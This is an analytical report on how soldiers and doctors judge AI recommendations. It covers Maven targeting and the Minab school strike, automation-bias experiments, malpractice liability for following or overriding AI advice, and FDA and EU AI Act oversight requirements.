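Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a commander looking at a screen full of structures and heat signatures. The aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, and the AI highlights one building. Talbert worries that the software has already narrowed the commander's options, because she can reject that building but can't choose one it never showed her.

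A proposed target traditionally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders before a crew strikes it. Maven now comes between the first intelligence and the later reviews. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a report that twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over two thousand support staff in the Iraq War. But a smaller staff has fewer people who might recognise a site or remember something about it.

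### What she can check in the time available

How long a check takes depends on the question. These examples are illustrative:

| Question | Evidence from outside the system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a vehicle here? | Another camera, or a person on the ground | Camouflage, decoys, bad weather |
| Does it belong to the enemy? | Hours of watching where it goes | The enemy may imitate civilians |
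| Is this building still military? | A recent image, or a local source | The image may not show who is inside |
| Would destroying it help? | The opinion of people who know the enemy | Nobody may ever find out |

With ten minutes, a commander may be able to confirm that a building exists but not who uses it.

Even on the easiest question, the software hasn't always been better than people. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. The software may well have improved since. But if the overall figures still held, and each answer were a yes or no with independent errors, Maven would be right in about 22% of its disagreements with an analyst. An analyst who usually overrode it would therefore be judging well, even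 though this might look like aversion to algorithms.

Unlike a tumour, an enemy army can adapt to the software used to detect it. If it learns what the software looks for, it can hide those features or build a decoy that fools a second sensor too. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* warns that hostile or incomplete data can distort AI-supported decisions in unpredictable ways. Even without deception, Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* points out, military problems tend to be ambiguous and reliable data sparse.

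Secrecy makes AI advice on targets harder to judge, because an officer may see that a site is listed as a headquarters but not have access to the source of that claim.

Officers may also get feedback late or not at all. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) describes the three stages of the usual American review after a strike. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to determine what happened and how it affected the mission. A missile that hits the building its crew aimed at could pass the first two stages even if that building was the wrong one to hit.

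### Cadets who had to identify aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran the most informative of the three studies, because they recorded people's first answers and knew the right ones. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at images of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. A guide showed them what to look for in the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

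In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation from an adviser, described as either an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change the first answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in nine countries in 2022.

The table covers the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from the guide.

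| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

By either measure, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as the public. But the public scored only 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so part of the gap may come from the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores, which makes this less likely, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

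Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. This conclusion looks unsafe because the total number of rounds in the table seems to include those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 rounds of AI advice, almost the number in the table. A cadet who was right, received right advice and sensibly changed nothing would then count as having rejected it. The 44.4% is therefore very weak evidence of how cadets treat advice that is surprising and right.

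The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and an officer should prefer a tested system. But the researchers designed the "tested" adviser to be right no more often than the other one, so the result doesn't show that the cadets could tell right advice from wrong.

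Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but the cadets were also volunteers from a selective academy, and they took the test three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

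### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). It found that people with the least AI background were slightly inclined to reject AI advice, while those with a little more were inclined to follow it too readily. This second tendency levelled off among people with the most background. Kahn and colleagues compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

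If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course could take an officer from distrusting AI too much to trusting it too much. But the study compared different people and didn't follow anyone as they learned. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so a high score for AI background mostly reflected having used AI or heard about it.

In the comparison with the cadets, AI background made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong advice. That doesn't refute the earlier result, because the analysis tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curved relationship.

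### Israeli personnel and strikes that could kill civilians

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to a real targeting decision by using a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion. A reader's summary below Schneier's post adds that both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and that the second showed participants three pieces of source data.

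These results show whose advice the participants preferred, but not whether they were wrong to reject the AI's. There is no verifiable correct answer to whether a strike is worth a given number of civilian lives, and a refusal may have been the better decision. The effect of the explanations is just as hard to interpret. The abstract describes people's evaluations as more thoughtful, but a merely persuasive explanation would also have made them less averse to the AI. An officer who is given the source data can at least check it.

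In Gaza, by contrast, operators reportedly approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. The paper mentions these reports in a passage that another reader quotes below Schneier's post. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an operator who approved a doubtful target may have been following a rule set by commanders, and an experiment on individual operators would not test the commanders' choice, which mattered most.

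### What senior officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and some will become generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, how much humans controlled it and the number of civilians killed.

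| Change in the description | Effect on trust (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

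Civilian deaths mattered far more than anything else in the table, but average trust in the technologies with the most civilian casualties was still 0.47, only just below the middle of the scale. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

The descriptions told these officers how many civilians had died and how much the technology had helped, but a commander deciding whether to follow a recommendation doesn't know either. The survey therefore shows what kind of technology officers would like to have, but not whether they would notice a bad recommendation. Lushenko also acknowledges that the survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

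### Why officers look warier than doctors

The contrast between doctors and officers is partly due to how they were studied. The studies in which doctors deferred to AI counted how often they repeated its mistakes, while Lushenko asked officers how they felt about AI. Doctors also express scepticism in surveys, so officers who say they distrust AI may be as easily misled by it at work as doctors are.

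The cadets' behaviour is better evidence, but they could check the AI's advice more easily than the doctors in the chatbot trial could. The cadets could compare a wing with a picture of one, whereas a doctor reading a page of diagnostic reasoning has many claims to examine.

Accepting advice to strike also means agreeing to kill someone. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed others less for harmful inaction than for equally harmful action, which could make refusing a strike feel safer than approving it. In an experiment, refusing is safe, since no real soldiers will come under fire if a participant leaves a target alone.

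In real operations, rejecting a machine's advice can be deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and acted on their own judgement. This is one of the few military examples of correct advice that contradicted the people who received it.

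The cadets had only seconds to look at each aircraft, but they made ten decisions, not hundreds, and about half the recommendations were wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) that reported more automation-bias errors when people used consistently accurate automation than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has just approved ninety-nine good targets may look less carefully at the hundredth. Her superiors may also want more targets as a war goes on. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official said that after about two weeks, commanders have worked through their prepared list of targets and start demanding new ones.

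### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

If it takes half an hour to find a recent image of a site, examine it and ask whether civilians use it, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Fifty analysts could finish in ten hours, but one working around the clock would need about three weeks. US Central Command, which ran the attack, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one.

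### The school in Minab

On that first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the US military still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that Central Command relied on coordinates based on outdated data. But satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows play markings on the ground. One intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into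 Maven with its old label, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

This advice was wrong, but it probably surprised nobody, because an officer would expect to see a Revolutionary Guard facility on such a list. Maven and the people who reviewed its output relied on the same outdated record, so their agreement added little evidence that the target was valid. A recent photograph would have provided independent evidence.

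It remains unclear why nobody corrected the record in time. In March, TRT World, relaying the New York Times, listed the failure to verify the data as an unanswered question. In July, CNN's sources gave a partial answer. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons' Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn* adds that senior commanders bypassed such warnings, which two sources attributed to "expediency".

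Officials involved in the internal investigation also told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that checks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

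These accounts come from unnamed people, and the investigation is unpublished. If they are accurate, some staff relied on Maven for a check it may not have been meant to do. The accounts don't show that an algorithm misread an image or picked out the school by itself. The old label could also have misled officers working on paper, though a slower process might have given someone time to look at a photograph. Commanders who went ahead despite knowing about the warnings weren't simply deferring to a machine.

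The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The mission also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has published no finding, and in October officials planned to withhold the internal report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

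Other commanders may have had little chance to learn from the mistake. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon hadn't ordered the third stage of the usual review, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. A US official told CNN that the internal investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

### Did Maven reduce civilian harm in Somalia?

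Shabibi tested supporters' claim that AI targeting makes strikes more accurate. Working for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, he looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived at an American special forces base in December 2017. He reports that civilian harm increased afterwards and that he found no evidence that Maven had reduced it.

The analysis counts against the claim that Maven made the campaign safer, but it can't show that Maven caused the increase. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms remains classified. Without that information for Somalia, nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, so harm might have risen even without Maven.

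Shabibi also describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, he writes that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim.

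If his account is true, the detection was correct but the attack was still a mistake. Like the pneumonia model, the software assessed something other than what mattered, which was whether the people in the vehicle were a threat.

### Plans that nobody can follow

Advice on plans is more likely than advice on targets to be both surprising and good. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the more creative an AI system's strategic advice is, the harder it will be for commanders to understand. The essay also raises the question of how commanders could ever be justified in trusting such "alien oracles".

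Commanders could at least check parts of a plan. If a system recommends moving supplies along a slow mountain road instead of the main highway, staff can find out whether the bridges will hold the trucks and whether there is enough fuel, and they can ask a rival team to look for ways to defeat the plan. But the plan's success may depend on the enemy not expecting that route, which no calculation can confirm in advance. Even if the convoy gets through, that would not show the mountain road was the better choice, because the convoy might have got through on the highway too.

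None of the three studies tested this kind of advice. The cadets identified aircraft, the Israeli personnel considered strikes, and Lushenko's officers rated technologies whose results they already knew.

### What the Pentagon requires

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires that the weapons be tested realistically and that the people who authorise or operate them follow the law of war.

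The directive governs weapons, which in this sense don't include software that recommends a target and leaves the decision to a person. It therefore doesn't say how long an officer must spend on a recommendation or what evidence she must check. Even for weapons, "appropriate" is open to interpretation. Lushenko notes that officials and scholars often use the term interchangeably with "meaningful human control", and that it is unclear how to measure either.

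The American position on advisory systems is mainly the principle that AI should assist commanders without replacing them, and shouldn't make decisions such as whether to use lethal force (War Room, 2024). The reports on Minab don't suggest that software launched the missiles by itself, so the strike seems to have complied with this principle. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

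The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, whether a person or a program proposed the target, so approval alone is not enough. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take them. What is feasible for an officer depends on how many targets she has to review and how many people can help her. In the Iran war, the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and the defence secretary had dismantled most of the units that might have checked the school.

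## Who is blamed when a professional follows or overrides AI advice?

Courts sanction lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings, whichever tool produced them, and military commanders are responsible for the strikes they order. A doctor's position is more complicated because she can injure a patient by following bad advice or by overriding good advice, and the law may treat the two mistakes differently.

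### Four outcomes for a doctor

Price, Gerke and Cohen's *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set out when American doctors might be liable for following or rejecting AI advice. Their chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) restated this analysis using the example of a patient with chronic migraines. The usual treatment is a drug they call Oldrug. A cancer drug they call Newdrug seems to reduce migraines dramatically but can have severe side effects.

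An American doctor commits malpractice if she injures a patient by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in her specialty would do. If a program recommends Newdrug, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it and prescribes Newdrug | Patient recovers, no liability | Patient injured, doctor probably liable |
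| She overrides it and prescribes Oldrug | Patient injured, doctor probably not liable | Patient recovers, no liability |

The doctor makes a mistake in two of these outcomes but is likely to be liable for only one of them. When the program recommends Oldrug instead, she is probably liable if she rejects the advice and Newdrug injures the patient, but not if she accepts it and Oldrug turns out to be the wrong choice. Her liability depends on which drug she prescribed and whether it hurt the patient, not on what the program recommended.

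Suppose she gets 100 recommendations to use Newdrug, 69 are right (the same share as in the X-ray example), and every wrong choice injures a patient. If she follows all the recommendations, she injures 31 patients and could be liable to every one of them, whereas if she overrides them all, she injures 69 and is probably liable to none. Price and his co-authors conclude, in a passage Ridley quotes in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, that the legally safest way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool". In *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability for Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), they wrote that they expected fear of liability to make doctors reject counterintuitive advice even when it was correct.

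However, a recommendation that surprises a doctor isn't always for an unusual treatment. She may have missed a change in the guidelines, in which case the legal risk comes from rejecting the recommendation. She should therefore first check whether a guideline supports it.

The standard of care changes as doctors change what they do. According to HealthExec, Price and his co-authors expect that following AI advice will become a defence well before rejecting it becomes a fault. One reason is the "respectable minority" rule, which protects a doctor who does what a respectable minority of the profession does, even if the practice is out of date. Once enough competent doctors follow a tool's unusual advice, the rule could protect them, and it would still protect doctors who ignore the tool. The handbook chapter therefore plays down a worry raised by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau that the law will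 push doctors to defer to AI until they lose their skills.

Common practice may also become a weaker defence. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a summary of malpractice law that puts less weight on custom and more on reasonable care, according to Medical Economics (2025). A doctor who overrode good AI advice might then find it harder to defend herself by showing that most colleagues would have done the same. But when the handbook chapter was written, no court was known to have directly decided how AI advice affects the standard of care, so all of this is prediction.

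### What potential jurors think

In many American malpractice trials, jurors decide whether the doctor acted reasonably. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how American adults make that judgment. Each participant read one version of a story in which an AI system advises a doctor on chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, recommending either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The analysis used the answers of the 1,356 participants who had understood the story.

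Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
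|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected that advice and gave the unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.07 |
| Rejected that advice and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The published rating in the last column's third row is 60.07, an obvious misprint. The article's other figures imply about 6.07.)

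The doctor in the last row gave standard care, so participants who followed the legal analysis would have rated her well above the doctor in the third row. The Americans in 2020 rated her slightly lower instead, and the later groups showed no clear preference. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two ratings statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a gap of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among the Americans. That is larger than the 0.71-point gap between the Americans' ratings for accepting and rejecting standard advice, which the study treats as important.

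Because the treatment always caused harm, rejected advice was always right and accepted advice was always wrong. The experiments therefore show how people judge a doctor after a bad result, which is only part of her legal risk:

P(found liable) = P(harm) × P(found liable | harm)

If jurors are equally harsh on doctors who follow wrong advice and doctors who override right advice, the incentive in the migraine example reverses. Following all 100 recommendations leaves 31 injured patients who might win a case, and overriding them all leaves 69. The doctor would then be legally safest following surprising advice whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

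A doctor would be unwise to rely on this. The participants heard no expert witnesses. In a real trial, an expert could tell jurors how alarming a cancer specialist would find a fivefold dose. Judges also decide some cases as a matter of law, and many others settle before reaching a jury.

### Reading a brain scan once or twice

The order in which a doctor works may also affect how jurors see her decision to override AI. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, presented 282 people with a hypothetical lawsuit. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. A radiologist must check his brain scan for bleeding before doctors can safely give him a drug that could make bleeding worse. The AI system correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The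 patient gets the drug and suffers permanent brain damage.

Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI result already available. The others read that he had looked first without the AI and then again with it. In both versions, he gave the same wrong answer each time he looked.

| | Found that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care |
|---|---|
| One reading, after seeing the AI result | 106 of 142 (75%) |
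| Two readings, the first without AI | 74 of 140 (53%) |

The outcome for the patient was the same in the second arrangement, where the radiologist read the image on his own before seeing the AI's warning. It may still be reasonable to blame him less, because an independent first reading is evidence that he took care. But he rejected the same correct warning in both arrangements, and looking twice doesn't show that he had a good reason to reject it.

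According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the 53% is close to the share who blamed a radiologist when no AI was involved. AJMC also reports earlier findings that people were less likely to blame a radiologist for a wrong conclusion if the AI had reached it too. In the same team's previous experiment, described by Xi and Shroff (2025) in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, participants blamed the radiologist more if the AI had found the problem, and less if they saw data on the AI's accuracy. A radiologist worried about being sued therefore has a reason to agree with the AI.

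In the 2026 experiment, the AI's advice was correct and the professional overrode it. The experiment doesn't show whether two readings would protect a radiologist from blame if the AI had also missed the bleed, or if the radiologist had dropped a correct first answer because the AI disagreed.

### How doctors see the risk

Doctors seem to largely agree with Price and his co-authors about the safest way to use AI. *It's still 100% on me* interviewed 19 American doctors about an imaginary tool that recommends drugs. All but one said they would make their own decision first, check it against guidelines and consult the tool last. They also had medical reasons, such as wanting to pay attention to the patient. But one had testified in a case where a doctor departed from the guidelines after consulting a colleague and was liable for the patient's injury. The witness expected the same result if the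 opinion came from an AI tool.

Some doctors were afraid even to look at the AI's recommendation. Their electronic records already display warnings about dangerous drugs, and a doctor has to click to confirm that she has considered the risk, which leaves a record. The doctors didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would count against them in the same way. Another doctor wanted to give feedback on the tool about patients with several illnesses, but worried about how a ticked box would look in a lawsuit. If many doctors feel this way, the developer may never hear about errors that doctors spot.

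Almost all of the doctors would consult a specialist or pharmacist about a difficult case and record the answer, even if they already agreed with the tool. A second opinion is a sensible way to check a surprising recommendation, but if nobody doubts the recommendation, the specialist may be spending time mainly to protect the first doctor legally.

Doctors elsewhere fear being blamed whether they follow AI advice or override it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists worried about their legal position if a tool flagged a suicide risk and they disagreed. A British GP quoted in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* feared that "a patient will sue me for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making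 in Jordan* said the lack of clear law made them less willing to rely on AI. These interviews don't show how often such fears have changed a patient's treatment.

### Can the doctor judge a warning about an opaque system?

A doctor who follows wrong AI advice might expect the software's developer to share the blame. For drugs, American law limits the manufacturer's share through the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets a drug company meet its duty to warn about a product's risks by adequately warning the doctor. The doctor knows the patient and can judge how the warning applies. Malpractice and informed-consent law then require the doctor to tell the patient what they need to know.

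According to *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026), the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect an AI developer from a claim that it failed to warn the patient if its software advises a doctor. If a chatbot advises the patient directly, that protection disappears because there is no doctor to receive the warning. In one test, researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take the Covid drug Paxlovid with verapamil, a heart and blood-pressure drug. Any prescriber would recognise that the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure, but ChatGPT reported no interaction.

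Courts have not decided what kind of claim an injured patient would have against the chatbot's developer. In May 2025 a federal court let a claim proceed that treated a chatbot as a defective product, but the parties settled before an appeals court could review the decision.

Etkin and Joralemon think doctors may face the more urgent problem. As more patients take advice from chatbots, a court could decide that a careful doctor would have asked about that advice. In a survey of nearly 1,700 American doctors, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI. Etkin and Joralemon recommend asking every patient about AI use and recording why the doctor accepted or rejected any advice. The doctor would then have to judge advice that she never requested and that the patient may already have followed.

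The doctrine assumes that the doctor can judge the warning, which she can do without knowing how the drug works. If the label warns against combining Paxlovid with verapamil, she only has to find out whether her patient takes verapamil. Some warnings about AI are just as usable, such as "not tested on children" or "often mistakes a loop in a blood vessel for an aneurysm". The doctrine can therefore apply even to an opaque AI system.

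But a warning that the system is wrong for 5 patients in 100 gives a doctor nothing to look up, so the assumption fails for errors like these unless she can verify the advice another way. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* makes a stronger argument about language models. When a model generates a convincing but made-up chain of evidence, a busy doctor may be less able than the developer to detect the problem, though the doctrine assumes the opposite. She could look up a made-up reference, as a lawyer can, but only if she had the time.

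### Developers and hospitals

The doctrine covers only failures to warn. A patient could instead claim that the software's design was defective, for instance because the developer trained it mostly on data from white patients. According to the handbook chapter, however, most American courts have hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, apparently because a doctor makes the final decision. The doctor's review can thus protect the developer from liability even when it does little for the patient. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls it a "legal fiction" that such systems are only advisory, because doctors are unlikely to catch most of their errors, especially if their hospital has told them that the system performs better than they do.

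In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen argue that hospitals should be broadly liable for injuries caused by negligence on their premises, unless a developer withholds the information they need to monitor its system. Hospitals can monitor a system better than individual doctors can, because they can follow its results across thousands of patients.

Making hospitals liable could discourage them from adopting useful software. In the handbook chapter's example, there are 150 injuries a year, and doctors, hospitals and developers each pay for 50. If AI reduces the injuries but hospitals must also pay the doctors' share, they save money only if AI prevents more than half of the injuries. If injuries fall by 60%, to 60, hospitals pay for 40 and are better off. If injuries fall by 40%, to 90, hospitals pay for 60 and are worse off, although 60 fewer patients get hurt.

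### The American test for unregulated software

Whether a doctor can judge a recommendation for herself also helps determine whether the software is a medical device. Under the law that the FDA interprets in its 2026 guidance, software for clinicians escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
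3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional. (Software that advises patients counts as a device.)
4. It is meant to let her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software show the doctor any missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. But the condition concerns what the software is meant to let doctors do, so a product can meet it even if busy doctors never review anything. The FDA suggests only that some developers may need to test whether people can use the information.

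The FDA also wants recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources. A program that estimates heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device rules, but not if it also uses genetic data with no established relevance. Software that finds a pattern unknown to medicine will therefore usually need FDA oversight, and exempt programs will mostly give advice a well-read doctor could have anticipated.

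The FDA issued the guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing the 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29. In 2022, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options. It now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that offers only one, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the statute or explained how developers should decide that only one option is appropriate. Doctors may lose a useful prompt to compare treatments, although a list padded with unsuitable drugs wouldn't have helped them much.

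The FDA still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, such as a program that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours, but its reasoning has changed. It used to hold that such software failed the third condition for exemption. It now holds that the software fails the fourth, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

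The FDA is concerned that urgency increases automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the agency for supporting this with a single aeronautics article from 2004. Haste can also reduce this bias, as it seemed to with the hurried breast radiologists who dismissed most of the unexpected marks.

The software's exemption from device rules doesn't protect the doctor from a lawsuit, and it could weaken her defence. A patient's lawyer might argue that the software gave the doctor everything she needed to spot the mistake. She also couldn't cite an FDA clearance, which the handbook chapter lists as one factor that could help make following AI part of the standard of care.

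### What Article 14 asks for in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight does not exempt the systems from regulation. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The precautions must suit the level of risk. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, two qualified people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

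Another article requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital would probably break that rule if it gave the job to a junior doctor but expected her never to contradict the system. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation or require a separate explanation for each one. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't help a commander who is shown a doubtful target.

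Article 14 doesn't settle who pays an injured patient. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Beyond Automation* describes new European product-liability rules that cover software, including AI, but notes that their effect will depend on how each country implements them and that professional negligence is a separate question. A German doctor's liability, for example, will still depend heavily on what a court-appointed expert thinks of her decision.

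The high-risk duties have also been delayed. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, moved them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that help judges apply the law. The second applies to AI in products that already have their own European safety rules, a group that included medical devices when the EU passed the Act in 2024. Until those dates, a doctor may still have to answer for what she does with AI advice she can't make sense of, but she can't use Article 14 to insist on a system she is able to oversee.

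## How can the human check be improved, and where should it be dropped?

A hospital that holds its doctors responsible for AI advice can try to help them judge it better by changing what they see alongside a recommendation, when they see it and whom they consult about it. If the system does better without the doctors, the hospital can stop asking them to check the recommendations.

Doctors have a lot of room to improve at judging AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered clinical questions with 70.8% accuracy alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. Doctors switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. The researchers knew what each doctor had answered without help, so these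 figures describe advice that contradicted the doctor's own answer. At those rates, a doctor's decisions to override the model would be right more often than wrong only if the model was wrong in more than about 36% of their disagreements.

An arrangement that raises one of these percentages by lowering the other hasn't made her a better judge.

### A traffic light beside the recommendation

The team that planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses has since tried to protect doctors from such errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations when they wanted to. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two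 signals:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give the doctors a realistic idea of how good it was overall
- an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for the case in front of them, based on the average from three language models of different families

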